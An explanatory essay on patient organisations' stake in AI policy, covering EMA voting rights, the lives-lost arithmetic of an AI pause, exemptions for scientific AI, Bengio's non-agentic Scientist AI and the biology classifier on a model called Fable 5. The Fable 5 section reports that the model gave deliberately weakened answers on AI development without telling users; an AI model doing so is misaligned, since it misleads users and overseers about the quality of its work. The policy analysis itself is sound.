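Patient organisations in Europe have just won a dispute about whether patients should vote on new medicines. The European Medicines Agency's main committee, the Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use, recommends whether to license a drug. Patients have long sat on some of the agency's other committees, but they have not been voting members of this one. In 2023 the European Commission proposed giving them four voting seats on it as part of a wider reform of medicines law.

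National governments opposed patients' votes. In March 2025 the European Patients' Forum and EURORDIS, an alliance of rare-disease groups, warned that negotiators were about to drop them. On 4 June the governments agreed a position that removed the votes and cut the number of patient members on the committee that monitors drug safety. More than 70 other organisations joined the protest, according to the European Patients' Forum's *Patient organisations call for guarantee of voting rights and meaningful involvement* (2025). Virginie Bros-Facer, the head of EURORDIS, argued that votes were "not symbolic" but recognised patients as equal partners.

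Supporters could point to the agency's own 2022 study. *Statement backing EU patient representation gains more support* (Levinson) reports that in more than half of cases, patients' contributions had led the agency's staff to reflect more deeply on a decision. That shows patients are useful in the discussion even without a vote, though officials can more easily ignore them if they don't have one.

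Negotiators restored the votes in December 2025, when they also agreed to merge five of the agency's committees into two. Walker reported in *Landmark agreement on EU pharma package* that the European Patients' Forum welcomed the result. The final compromise in the Council of the European Union's *Regulation laying down Union procedures for the authorisation and supervision* (2026) is less generous than the Commission's proposal. Patient organisations get two members on each of the two committees, but each pair shares a single vote. On the main committee, that will be one vote out of a total of between 29 and 36. Unlike other members, the patient organisations' members cannot lead the assessment of a drug.

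Governments adopted the package in September 2026, and the European Parliament approved it on 25 November, according to Euronews' *European Parliament approves new EU medicines rules. What happens next?* (2026). Officials expected the rules to apply from 2028, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Meeting Summary* (2026).

The agency still has to decide which patients may serve. Committee members must not have interests in the drug industry that could affect their impartiality, and must publish a yearly declaration of their interests, including indirect ones. It is unclear whether a job at an organisation funded mostly by drug companies would disqualify someone. The agency's management board will write the detailed procedures. A strict rule could exclude many of the most experienced representatives, including people from the umbrella groups that campaigned for the votes.

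The new law also bars members from taking part in discussions or decisions about a drug if they have a conflict of interest over it. The agency could apply this to anyone whose organisation takes money from the drug's maker, and still let that person take part in other decisions. Such a rule would have affected 11% of the FDA meetings that Kanter and Mankowitz studied, whereas excluding everyone with ties to any funded group would have affected 38%.

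## Whether patient groups would oppose a pause in AI development

No patient group appears to have taken a public position on an AI pause, even though a bill to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) has been before Congress since September 2026. Any forecast of what these groups would do has to start from what patients would lose from a pause and what the groups have already said about AI.

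The usual case against a pause depends on four claims: that advanced AI will bring cures for major diseases, that a pause would delay those cures, that the delay would cause more deaths than the pause would prevent by making a catastrophe less likely, and that patients may fairly accept the remaining danger, much as they accept the dangers of an experimental drug.

### Who has made the argument

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that millions of copies of AI systems smarter than Nobel Prize winners, working together, could fit a century of scientific progress into a decade and perhaps cut deaths from cancer by 95%. Amodei also has a personal reason to care about delays. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, he spoke about a treatment that came too late for his father (Singh, 2026,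 *At Anthropic’s $81 Billion Nasdaq Debut, Dario Amodei Spoke About His Father*).

In *The costs of caution*, the journalist Kelsey Piper argued that if AI can do the work of human scientists, a cure that people might otherwise find in 2200 could arrive within years, so anyone who wants to slow AI down has to consider the people who will die waiting. The investor Marc Andreessen was much harsher, claiming that slowing AI will lead to deaths and that this "is a form of murder" (Fortune, 2023).

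The philosopher Nick Bostrom has worked out the argument in most detail. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares building superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". The condition includes aging as well as disease, so everyone has it. Bostrom counts only people alive now. In his simplest calculation, they have about 40 years left on average, and would have about 1,400 if superintelligence ended disease and aging. Launching it would then raise their average life expectancy if the chance of it killing everyone were below about 97% (1 − 40/1,400).

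That figure compares launching superintelligence with never launching it, so it does not count against a pause of a few years. Bostrom's analysis is the most elaborate version of the opportunity-cost argument, and it supports one kind of pause. When he adds the possibility that safety research makes progress before launch, the best course is often to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

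### Whether AI will bring the cures

AI companies have made their medical promises more specific. In a video for investors released on 10 November 2026, Amodei predicted that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. Karl Lauterbach, Germany's former health minister, replied that this was impossible, according to *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026). In August, Amodei had conceded that the fairest criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not delivered on their promises (Constantin, *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*, 2026). By March, Piper, who had warned about the harm caused by caution, was asking where the promised progress was (Piper, *Why hasn't AI cured cancer?*, 2026).

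In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted how often drugs discovered with AI had passed each phase of clinical trials. Of 24 drugs, 21 had passed Phase 1, better than the usual 70%. Four of ten had passed Phase 2, close to the usual third. If those rates held and AI-discovered drugs did no better than others in Phase 3, about nine in every hundred would pass all three phases, compared with six or seven in every hundred other drugs. That would be a useful improvement, but ten drugs are too few to establish it.

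One of the most encouraging results came in 2025 from rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs. Insilico Medicine had used AI to choose the drug's target and design the molecule. Over 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost 20. But the trial had only 71 patients in four groups, and it was too short to show whether the drug lengthens life.

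These drugs came from AI systems much weaker than today's, so their record is little evidence of what future systems could do. Scientists who work on the diseases tend to expect slower progress than the companies do. The Information's *Why Scientists See AI Leaders as False Prophets* described their doubts in August 2026. The cancer researcher Trey Ideker told Fortune (2025) that AI would match every patient to the best existing treatment by 2030. But he would bet against AI being able to design a new drug in real time by then for a patient whose tumour resists all existing treatments.

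Emilia Javorsky, a physician who lost a parent to cancer, goes further in the Center for Humane Technology's *Why superintelligence won't cure cancer*, arguing that companies are using a false promise to justify a dangerous race. Javorsky works for the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause, so she has a side in the dispute, as Amodei does. Advanced AI seems very likely to help produce new treatments, but whether it will cure most cancers within ten years is a guess.

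### How much a pause would delay them

Suppose scientists take five years to find a promising compound, and a company then spends six years on trials and one waiting for the FDA's decision. If AI cut the first stage to six months, the total would fall from 12 years to seven and a half, and even instant discovery would leave seven. Anthropic's founders told investors that its AI can cut the time to write a trial report "from months to minutes". That helps, but most of a trial is spent waiting to see what happens to the patients.

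Past experience also suggests that better tools do not automatically produce more drugs. OpenAI cites "Eroom's law", the finding by Jack Scannell and colleagues that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research halved about every nine years for decades. Over the same period, scientists learned to read genes cheaply and test compounds by the million. OpenAI presents the decline as a problem for AI to solve, but it could equally mean that the obstacle is one AI can't easily remove.

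Amodei anticipated this objection in 2024, arguing that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and that a very effective one can get through quickly. A trial does need far fewer patients to detect a very large benefit than a modest one, and companies got COVID-19 vaccines through trials in less than a year. If AI made drugs more likely to work, patients would get more cures from the same number of trials, which could matter more than faster discovery. But a trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's would still have to follow people for years, however good the drug was.

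Patients might hardly notice a pause at first, because scientists could keep using existing AI models and companies could keep testing the drugs those models had helped to find. The loss would come later, when drugs that only more capable models could find arrived late. A one-year pause might delay those drugs by a year and others hardly at all.

### Lives lost to delay and lives lost to catastrophe

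Even if every cure arrived late by the full length of the pause, the pause could still save more lives than it cost. Counting only people alive now, it does so if

Δ*p* × *N* > *T* × *L*

where Δ*p* is the fall in the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone, *N* is the world's population, *T* is the length of the pause in years, and *L* is the number of lives AI would eventually save each year. A one-year pause moves every later cure back by a year, so the world loses one year of AI's full benefit.

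With 8.2 billion people, the risk of catastrophe has to fall by at least this many percentage points for the pause to be worthwhile:

| Lives AI would save each year | One-year pause | Five-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.012 | 0.061 |
| 10 million (roughly all cancer deaths) | 0.12 | 0.61 |
| 62 million (roughly all deaths) | 0.76 | 3.8 |

These thresholds are low. In a 2023 survey of nearly 2,800 AI researchers, the median respondent put the chance of AI causing human extinction or something comparably bad at 5%. If that estimate is right, a one-year pause that reduced the risk to 4.8% would save lives on balance even if AI were about to end all deaths from cancer.

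Counting years of life instead of lives further strengthens the case for the pause, because people who die of disease are mostly old. If each death that AI prevented added 15 years of life, and each victim of a catastrophe lost 40, the threshold for 10 million lives would fall from 0.12 to about 0.05 points. This adjustment would disappear if AI ended aging, since everyone would then have the same enormous number of years to lose. Including future generations, whom this calculation leaves out, would greatly increase the estimated harm from a catastrophe.

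The calculation also omits harms short of death. In a debate in The Argument, one writer was less worried than Piper about extinction but feared what AI could do to jobs and schools. In *Curing cancer won't redeem AI*, Teslo (2026) doubts that cures could make up for such harms. Teslo, who has a background in biology, thinks people mainly fear losing their sense of purpose and control over their lives, and that a promise of better health does not address that fear.

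The case for a pause is weakest on Δ*p*, because nobody knows how much a pause would reduce the risk, if at all. Safety researchers might need more advanced models to learn how to control them. Less careful developers in another country might use the time to catch up. If the pause did not make AI any safer, even a small delay to cures would be a pure loss. Opponents of a pause therefore have a stronger argument when they say it would not work than when they say cures are worth the danger.

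### A patient who would die during the pause

A pause that is good for the world can still be bad for a particular patient. Suppose advanced AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone when it arrives, and otherwise immediately ends all deaths. Without a pause, everyone has a 90% chance of surviving. With a one-year pause, a person must first live through the year, and then faces a smaller risk from AI. The higher their chance of dying during that year, the more the pause must reduce the risk from AI to improve their overall chance of surviving.

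| Chance of dying during the year | Fall in AI risk needed for the person to gain |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (a healthy young adult) | 0.09 points |
| 5% (someone in their eighties) | 4.7 points |
| 50% (someone with an advanced cancer) | No possible fall is enough |

A patient who is certain to die during the pause gains nothing from it, because the catastrophe it might prevent would come after the patient's death. Without the pause, that patient has some chance of a cure. In this example, anyone with more than a 10% chance of dying during the year is also better off without the pause, since even eliminating the danger from AI would not make up for the wait. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* similarly finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more.

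But these figures are based on the cure arriving on the same day as the AI. If a new drug needs five years of trials, a patient with one year to live will probably die with or without the pause, unless the company supplies the drug early through expanded access. The people who lose from a one-year pause are those who will die after the cure would have arrived but before it does. Many of them are healthy today and would lose years of life in a catastrophe. The patients with the most urgent need therefore have less at stake in a pause than it first appears.

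Few patients are purely self-interested. A dying woman with children may care more about whether they grow up than about a small chance of living longer herself. Others may feel they have little left to lose. No survey seems to have asked patients to choose between a faster cure and a lower risk to everyone.

### Consent

The main difference between dangerous AI and a dangerous drug is that nobody can refuse the risk from AI. A reader who commented on *The costs of caution* compared AI development to a risky flight on which "everyone is forced to board the plane".

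Medical treatments have also occasionally posed a risk to people other than the patient. In 1997 researchers showed that a virus carried by pigs could infect human cells. Patients were willing to take the risk, but the FDA halted trials of transplants from pigs because a patient who caught the virus might pass it to others. It let the trials resume once companies could test patients for the virus.

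Bostrom's comparison with surgery partly answers this. If everyone is going to die of aging or disease, everyone is a patient who could benefit from the operation. But surgeons do not operate on a whole town just because most of its residents would accept the odds. A healthy 25-year-old can reasonably want to wait until the surgeons have had more practice, while an 85-year-old may want to go ahead at once.

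Supporters of fast development can reply that a pause also lacks consent, because nobody asked the people who would die waiting. This is a fair point. Either policy exposes some people to a risk they did not choose, so consent alone cannot decide the question, and the decision belongs to governments that answer to everyone. Patients have a strong claim to be heard and may ask the public to accept some danger for their sake, but they cannot accept it on the public's behalf.

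### Emma Pierson's choice

Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has much to gain from a cure for cancer but still hopes that AI will develop more slowly. She explained why in a June 2026 essay in The Atlantic, *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*. Pierson learned at 20 that she carried a mutation that greatly raises the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Her mother, who also has it, developed breast cancer at 45. Pierson wrote the essay at 35, a few weeks after surgeons removed her ovaries. Amodei mentored her when she was a student.

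Pierson isn't confident enough that AI will cure cancer soon to bet her life on it. AI does best in fields such as chess, mathematics and coding, where it can practise endlessly and get immediate feedback. Cancer researchers have limited data, and they can't experiment freely on patients. She also thinks that scientists have barely begun to use the AI they already have. Her doctoral students now describe an analysis in plain English and let AI write the code.

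Pierson would welcome more powerful AI if a cure were its only result. She worries that institutions are not ready for its other effects, and cites the release of Anthropic's model Fable 5 that month as an example. Anthropic feared that people might use the model to develop biological weapons, so it blocked most basic questions about biology. For a time this made Fable 5 less useful for cancer research than weaker models. Within days the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic shut it down entirely.

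Pierson wrote that she hoped GPT-6, OpenAI's next major model, would disappoint. It did not, and AI systems have since solved several long-standing problems in mathematics. Anthropic has also released more capable versions of Fable. These advances came fastest in the kind of field where Pierson expected AI to excel, so they do not refute her doubts about AI curing cancer. But they make it more likely that if cures stay out of reach, it will be because of slow experiments and scarce data rather than a lack of intelligence.

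Anyone who shares Andreessen's view could answer that Pierson may choose to wait for a cure herself, but has no right to make other patients wait. Her situation also differs from that of someone with advanced cancer. She has a high chance of developing the disease, but doctors can screen her and operate early, so her chance of dying in any one year is low. On the arithmetic above, even a purely selfish person in her position might prefer a pause. Her essay shows that someone with a serious stake in cancer research can reasonably want AI to slow down, but it doesn't show that most patients would agree.

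Some people with similar worries reject a slowdown. In *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer*, Thayer (2026) wants AI companies to work on curing cancer instead of on AI that improves itself. Patients would then not have to choose between cures and safety, if the AI needed for the cures is not itself dangerous.

### What patient groups have said about AI

Patient groups have commented mostly on the AI that doctors and hospitals use. The fullest statement is *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2023) by the European Patients' Forum, which speaks for nearly 80 patient organisations. The 146 groups it surveyed before writing the paper were enthusiastic about better diagnosis and AI's help in discovering drugs. But the forum called regulation "critical" and asked governments to apply the EU's AI Act and medical device rules in full. It wanted doctors to stay in control of medical decisions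 and patients to help design AI tools from the start.

The forum later surveyed individuals on similar questions. The survey was open to patients, carers and patient representatives in 25 languages until August 2025, according to Data Saves Lives' *Take part in a Survey on the Use of AI in Healthcare*. The European Patients' Forum's *What do patients think about AI in healthcare?* (2026) reports 874 responses. Almost everyone thought AI could benefit healthcare, but 39% had little or no confidence in how hospitals and doctors were using it. The most common worry was the loss of human empathy, which 70% mentioned. If a doctor and an AI system disagreed about a diagnosis or treatment, only about 3% would side with the AI.

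The survey also suggests that patients hope for better care and diagnosis from AI more than for cures. Some 58% named research and new medicines as a major benefit, compared with 65% for more personal care and 63% for faster and more accurate diagnosis. People uninterested in AI probably did not respond, so the results may not represent European patients in general. The published findings do not cover superintelligence or a pause. Someone who wants strict rules for an AI system that reads X-rays might still want companies to develop better ones as fast as possible.

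Other groups have also focused on safety and personal data. Britain's Patients Association answered a call for evidence on AI from the country's medicines regulator in February 2026. EBO's *What Patients Expect from AI in the NHS*, published by a company that sells AI to hospitals, describes the response as putting safety ahead of speed of access. Melanoma Patient Network Europe held a meeting in 2024 to agree on a patient position on AI and on businesses that depend on patients' data. In September 2026 the European Patients' Forum joined other health organisations in a campaign to protect patient data as the EU revises its digital laws.

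Some patient advocates are tired of AI products. In the newsletter article *Come With Me If You Want To Live*, Zachary (2026) mocks the rush to build AI companions and assistants for people with cancer, and asks whether anyone has checked that patients want "yet another freaking platform".

Doctors have come closer than patient groups to taking a side on advanced AI. In September 2026 a new organisation, Physicians for AI Safety, said the world should take the risk of severe harm from AI as seriously as it takes pandemics and nuclear war. Six prominent physicians' organisations joined the statement, according to Deaton (2026) in *Physicians For AI Safety*. The statement does not call for a pause, and doctors do not speak for patients, but a patient group worried about AI would share that concern with respected medical organisations.

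### How different groups would probably react

Since none of these statements mentions a pause, predictions have to rely on how patient groups have behaved in other disputes. The closest precedent may be the fight over embryonic stem cells, because it concerned a research tool rather than a particular drug. In 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to existing cell lines, because making new ones meant destroying embryos. Patient groups, including the main American charity for type 1 diabetes, formed a coalition with universities and scientists to oppose the limits. In 2004 California voters approved $3 billion for the research, and in 2006 Congress passed a bill to lift the federal limits, but Bush vetoed it.

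Patients campaigned hard for stem-cell cures that were years away, so patient groups might oppose an AI pause even if AI's benefits are distant. But stem-cell scientists were working on specific diseases and could tell families what the limits on their research were delaying. Those limits also protected embryos, whereas an AI pause would aim to protect everyone, including the patients.

Groups for ALS and rare childhood diseases are the most likely to oppose a pause. Their members have few treatments or none, and they lose abilities that no later drug can restore. Some also need therapies designed for a single patient, and better AI might greatly speed up that work. But these groups usually campaign for a drug their members could take soon, and most would probably save their limited time and money for that.

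Large disease charities would probably avoid the subject until lawmakers drafted a pause bill that might affect medical research. They would then be more likely to ask lawmakers to protect that research than to oppose the whole bill. The European Patients' Forum and similar umbrella organisations already want governments to regulate AI, so opposing a pause outright would be awkward for them. They might accept one if patients had a say in its terms.

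The National Women's Health Network and Breast Cancer Action, which refuse drug company money, have long distrusted sellers who promise more than they can prove. They might distrust Amodei's predictions too, and either support a pause or stay out of the debate. Groups that campaign for evidence, such as the Treatment Action Group, could support or oppose a pause, because opposing unproven drugs does not commit them to a view on AI.

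Right-to-try campaigners would be inclined to oppose a pause, seeing it as another case of the government keeping cures from patients. But their central principle, that dying people may risk their own lives, does not justify endangering others. People who campaign for longer lifespans would probably be the most committed opponents, since Bostrom's argument applies directly to their cause. Most, however, do not represent patients with a particular disease.

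Most patient groups would probably not campaign against a pause that seemed to have little to do with their members, but they could quickly turn against one that stopped work on a promising treatment. The campaigns for saquinavir, eteplirsen and AMX0035 each had a specific drug and patients who could tell officials why they needed it. Opponents of a pause would have the same advantage if it halted a trial or took away a tool that scientists were using to treat a particular child.

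## Whether an exemption for scientific AI would satisfy patients

Lawmakers could try to avoid a fight with patient groups by exempting medical research from an AI pause. No patient group appears to have said whether it would accept such an exemption. Much would depend on what it covered, because "scientific AI" could mean a program that predicts protein shapes or the world's most powerful general model whenever a scientist uses it.

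### What an exemption could cover

The narrowest exemption would cover only specialised tools. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks, which helps chemists find places where a drug might attach. Emilia Javorsky, the physician who doubts that superintelligence will cure cancer, told the Center for Humane Technology that most of AI's progress in medicine comes from tools like this, which scientists train on carefully chosen data. Others read mammograms, predict whether a new compound will be toxic, or help surgeons check whether they have removed all of a tumour.

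A broader exemption would also allow non-agentic AI, which could answer any scientific question but would not pursue goals or act in the world. The broadest would allow any model, as long as people used it for medicine.

| Exempt systems | What researchers would lose | Main danger that would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised tools | New general models | People using the tools to design poisons or pathogens |
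| Non-agentic AI as well | New AI that plans and carries out research by itself | Misuse, and users who turn the system into an agent |
| Any model used for medicine | Very little | Nearly everything the pause was meant to prevent |

Even the specialised tools can be dangerous. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues, who used AI to find new drugs, reported that when they changed their software to seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, it proposed 40,000 in less than six hours, including the nerve agent VX. They did not make any of them, and making a nerve agent is much harder than proposing its structure. But the software relied on the same kind of toxicity prediction that Javorsky praises.

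### How Scientist AI is meant to work

The best-known design for a non-agentic system is Scientist AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They worry that AI agents trained to achieve goals may end up pursuing goals nobody intended. Their alternative would try to understand the world without wanting anything from it. It would work roughly as follows:

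1. The system studies data and proposes theories that could explain them.
2. It gives each theory a probability, which is higher for theories that are simple and fit the data well.
3. When someone asks a question, a second part of the system works out what each theory predicts.
4. It averages those predictions, giving more weight to the likelier theories, and reports the result as a probability.

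Suppose a researcher asks whether a compound will shrink a tumour. The system assigns a 50% probability to the theory that the compound blocks a signal the tumour needs, which would give it an 80% chance of working. It assigns 30% to the theory that the tumour can switch to another signal, which would cut the chance to 20%. The remaining 20% goes to the theory that too little of the compound reaches the tumour, which would leave a 5% chance. The overall chance that it will work is 0.5 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% + 0.2 × 5%, or 47%.

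The system could also suggest measuring how much of the compound gets into the tumour. If a lot does, the third theory is wrong, and the estimate rises to about 58%. A scientist would find that advice useful, and the AI could give it without controlling a laboratory.

No computer can consider every possible theory, so Bengio and colleagues would train a neural network to approximate the calculation. They expect the approximation to improve with more computing power. Nobody has yet shown that such a system would stay free of goals as it became very capable.

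Users could also make the model part of an agent. A company could ask it for the best next experiment, have a robot perform the experiment, feed back the result and repeat this thousands of times. The combined system would pursue a goal, although the model inside it would not. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem. To address it, an exemption would have to restrict what people connect to the model as well as the model itself.

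Requiring a person to approve every step of laboratory research might delay treatments only slightly. If an experiment takes two weeks and approval takes a day, the work takes about 7% longer. The same rule would severely slow research done entirely on computers, where an agent might take hundreds of steps in an hour.

Non-agentic design also does little to prevent misuse. A terrorist could still use a system with no goals of its own to learn which change would make a virus spread more easily, unless the system's developers blocked such answers.

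In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit, with about $30 million to develop Scientist AI. By late 2026 it did not appear to have released a system that drug researchers could use. For comparison, Javorsky puts spending on the race to superintelligence and its infrastructure at more than $540 billion in 2026 alone. If a pause exempted only Scientist AI and specialised tools, patients would therefore have to rely mostly on the specialised tools for some time.

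### What the ban bill and the declaration would allow

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban AI that outperforms people in most tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on "advanced" AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that "advanced" would mean systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations.

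Most specialised medical tools would fall below that threshold. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training AlphaFold 2 took about 3 × 10²¹ operations, less than 1/3,000 of the threshold. ESM3, a much larger model that designs proteins, took about 10²⁴. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

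But the bill has a second ban, which could affect medicine much more. It covers any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine, explains that the bill lists six such traits and that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of them. They include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to "uplift" the design of biological weapons.

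Anthropic has said that its model Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. On a plain reading, the bill would therefore ban Fable 5, even for a cancer laboratory that already uses it. Scientists could thus lose access to models they had when the pause began. A small protein-design model might also be banned if it helped people make toxins, because the ban on precursor traits appears to apply to systems of any size.

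The penalties could make laboratories more cautious than the bill requires. They include up to 20 years in prison, and Reason points out that they cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. A university unsure whether its model gives "uplift" might delete it rather than risk prosecution.

The sponsors have said little about how they would protect medical research. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary from early September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists no medical exemption. Sanders (2026) argues for the bill in *Pause AI Development NOW* without mentioning medicine. The sponsors may have thought the computing threshold was enough to protect medical research. The bill "faces long odds" in a Republican Congress (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*), so they have time to add an exemption before a vote.

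*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is a statement of principles for "keeping humans in charge of artificial intelligence", not a draft law, so it cannot give a laboratory permission to use anything. Its supporters include trade unions, religious organisations and Public Citizen, the consumer group that opposed right to try, but apparently no patient groups. If lawmakers based a bill on it, patients would still have to argue for an exemption in the bill.

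The Future of Life Institute, which supports the declaration, had already published a more specific demand. Its October 2025 statement, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Superintelligence ban*, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe. The ban would not cover specialised tools or general models that fall short of superintelligence. Patients would find it easier to accept than the Sanders bill, provided that everyone agreed on where superintelligence begins.

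### When Fable 5 stopped answering biology questions

Anthropic's release of Fable 5 in June 2026, with almost all biology questions blocked, was close to a test of these limits. A smaller AI system, called a classifier, checked each request, and a less capable model answered those that seemed to involve biology. Fortune (2026) reported that users could see when this happened. A separate restriction, on AI development, drew criticism because Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers without telling users. A visible refusal is much safer for medicine, because a scientist who unknowingly receives a weakened answer might abandon a good drug.

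Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains the decision. The model could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, and the knowledge needed to treat a disease often overlaps with the knowledge needed to cause one. Scientists have to grow a dangerous microbe to make some vaccines. They developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by studying the parts of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure collapse. Someone planning an attack could pass off a request as such research. Anthropic chose to block too much rather than hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it built a more precise filter.

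Emma Pierson criticised the limits' effect on cancer research in The Atlantic, but patient groups do not appear to have campaigned against them. This is only weak evidence that patient groups would tolerate similar limits under a pause, because researchers could still use other models, Anthropic had described the limits as temporary, and no patient could point to a treatment that had stopped.

On 7 August, two months after the launch, Anthropic announced a new classifier, a change that The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* called "a rewrite, not a removal". In Anthropic's tests, biology questions triggered the weaker model about 85% less often. Fable 5 could now help people understand symptoms, laboratory results and biology lessons, and help doctors with more clinical work. But it still would not help with virology, toxicology or designing molecules, and Anthropic acknowledged that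 it "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

Designing the filter involves the same trade-off as regulating drugs. Suppose people ask a million biology questions, and 100 come from someone planning harm. A very broad filter might block 900,000 harmless questions and 99 of the dangerous ones. If the number of harmless questions blocked were cut by 85%, the filter would block 135,000 of them and perhaps 95 of the dangerous ones. The change would help far more honest users than dishonest ones, but one of the four extra dangerous answers could contribute to a catastrophe.

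Anthropic loosened the limits in almost the opposite order from what a scientific-AI exemption would require. It began with everyday health questions because they carry little risk. Questions that might lead to a new drug are still blocked because they are harder to distinguish from questions about weapons. Anthropic wants to check who is asking those questions, and its Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to other models, including Mythos, with looser limits on biology.

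Checking identities is a promising way to run an exemption, but it would suit some patients better than others. A large cancer centre could easily show that it does legitimate research, but a parent running a rare-disease foundation from home might struggle to, even though families like that have organised much of the research on their children's diseases.

### What patient groups might accept

Patient groups' past campaigns suggest that they would judge an exemption mainly by whether it kept useful work going.

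Javorsky's view implies that specialised tools would do most of that work. On this view, medicine already has plenty of scientists and more ideas than it can afford to test, but lacks good data, laboratory capacity and money for experiments. Javorsky contrasts the hundreds of billions of dollars going into superintelligence with the $7.2 billion budget of America's National Cancer Institute. A pause could even help if investors moved some of their money into biology, but nothing would oblige them to, and many would probably put it elsewhere.

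However, scientists spend most of their day on work other than predicting protein shapes. Suppose it takes 60 months to find a promising compound, and specialised tools can speed up 15 of them. Making that work ten times faster would save 13.5 months. A general agent that halved the time for everything else, such as reading papers, writing code and planning experiments, would save another 22.5, so the exemption would preserve less than two-fifths of the possible gain. But if laboratory experiments took up most of the other 45 months, an agent would speed up much less of that time, and specialised tools might deliver most of the benefit. Nobody has measured this well enough to settle the argument.

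Patients would also want permission to come quickly. The Sanders bill would require companies to submit plans before developing advanced AI and to get approval before releasing it, but the department that would make those decisions does not exist. The pause would start at once, so a scientist who needed a new advanced model in the first month would have nobody to ask for approval.

A pause law could let low-risk medical tools go ahead unless officials objected within 30 days, as already happens with human trials of new drugs. That rule would be reckless for a system that might help people make weapons. Congress ended automatic approval for drugs in 1962 for a similar reason.

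Someone other than the developer would have to enforce the limits of the exemption. Anthropic wrote the rules for Fable 5, tested the filter and decided when to loosen it. It has reasons to avoid blocking too much, which loses customers, as well as too little, which risks a disaster. But its competitors may choose differently, and patients cannot appeal a developer's decisions. The bill's new department would be more independent, and a board of AI experts would advise it. Patient groups would probably ask for seats on that board, as AIDS activists did on research committees, and the board would need some doctors and biologists to judge medical exemptions.

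Patients would also want to know when the pause would end. Under the bill, it would last until the department was fully staffed and had issued clear rules, which could take years. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but the bureau did not open until a year later, and the Senate did not confirm a director until July 2013. Opponents of AI could prolong the pause by refusing to fund the department, and opponents of regulation might refuse too. The Future of Life Institute's conditions are even vaguer, because it is unclear who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus. Ending the pause on a fixed date unless Congress renewed it would reassure patients, but it would also give developers a reason to wait instead of making their systems safer.

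The US government has already tried a research pause with exemptions. In October 2014 it stopped funding experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause affected 21 projects, and the National Institutes of Health later allowed ten of them to continue. Some of these aimed to infect mice with the MERS virus so that researchers could test treatments. The government lifted the pause in December 2017, after writing new rules for reviewing such work. Officials were able to separate urgent medical research from the rest, but they only had 21 projects to consider. Thousands of laboratories use AI, so an office granting exemptions for AI would have to approve whole categories of tools or it would delay research.

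The parallel track is a more hopeful model for patients, because it gave people with AIDS access to drugs while the trials continued. An exemption could similarly let scientists use restricted AI while researchers tested whether more powerful systems were safe. But patients on the parallel track got the drug that researchers were testing, whereas patients under an exemption would get only the treatments that scientists could find without the more powerful systems. The parallel track also depended on trials that would produce an answer. A pause has no equivalent unless governments or companies pay for the safety research, and patients could reasonably make that funding a condition of their support.

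Large disease charities would probably accept an exemption that protected their existing research and gave them a say in the rules. Groups for ALS and rare childhood diseases might accept it too, if the scientists working on their diseases could keep their tools. These groups would be harder to satisfy if those scientists said that only a banned model could design a particular child's therapy.

### Whether the exemption would grow

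Those who want a strict pause have good reason to fear that companies would stretch any exemption for medicine. Orphan-drug status, which rewards companies for treating rare diseases, shows how this can happen. In 1983 it was a remedy for a neglected problem, but in 2024, 26 of the 50 new drugs that the FDA's drug centre approved were for rare diseases.

Congress wanted much of that growth. Scientists also learned to divide common cancers into rarer genetic types, which made more drugs eligible. But some companies used the law for drugs they needed little incentive to develop. Kaiser Health News reported in 2017 that more than 70 of about 450 orphan drugs had first won approval for common conditions. These included Humira, an arthritis drug that became the best-selling medicine in the world.

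The benefits of an exemption also spread. When Congress let Medicare negotiate some drug prices in 2022, it exempted drugs that treated only one rare disease. In 2025, after lobbying by companies and some patient groups, it extended the exemption to drugs that treat several. Supporters argued that the original rule discouraged companies from testing a drug against a second rare disease. That argument was sensible, and exceptions are hard to contain partly because each extension can be reasonable by itself.

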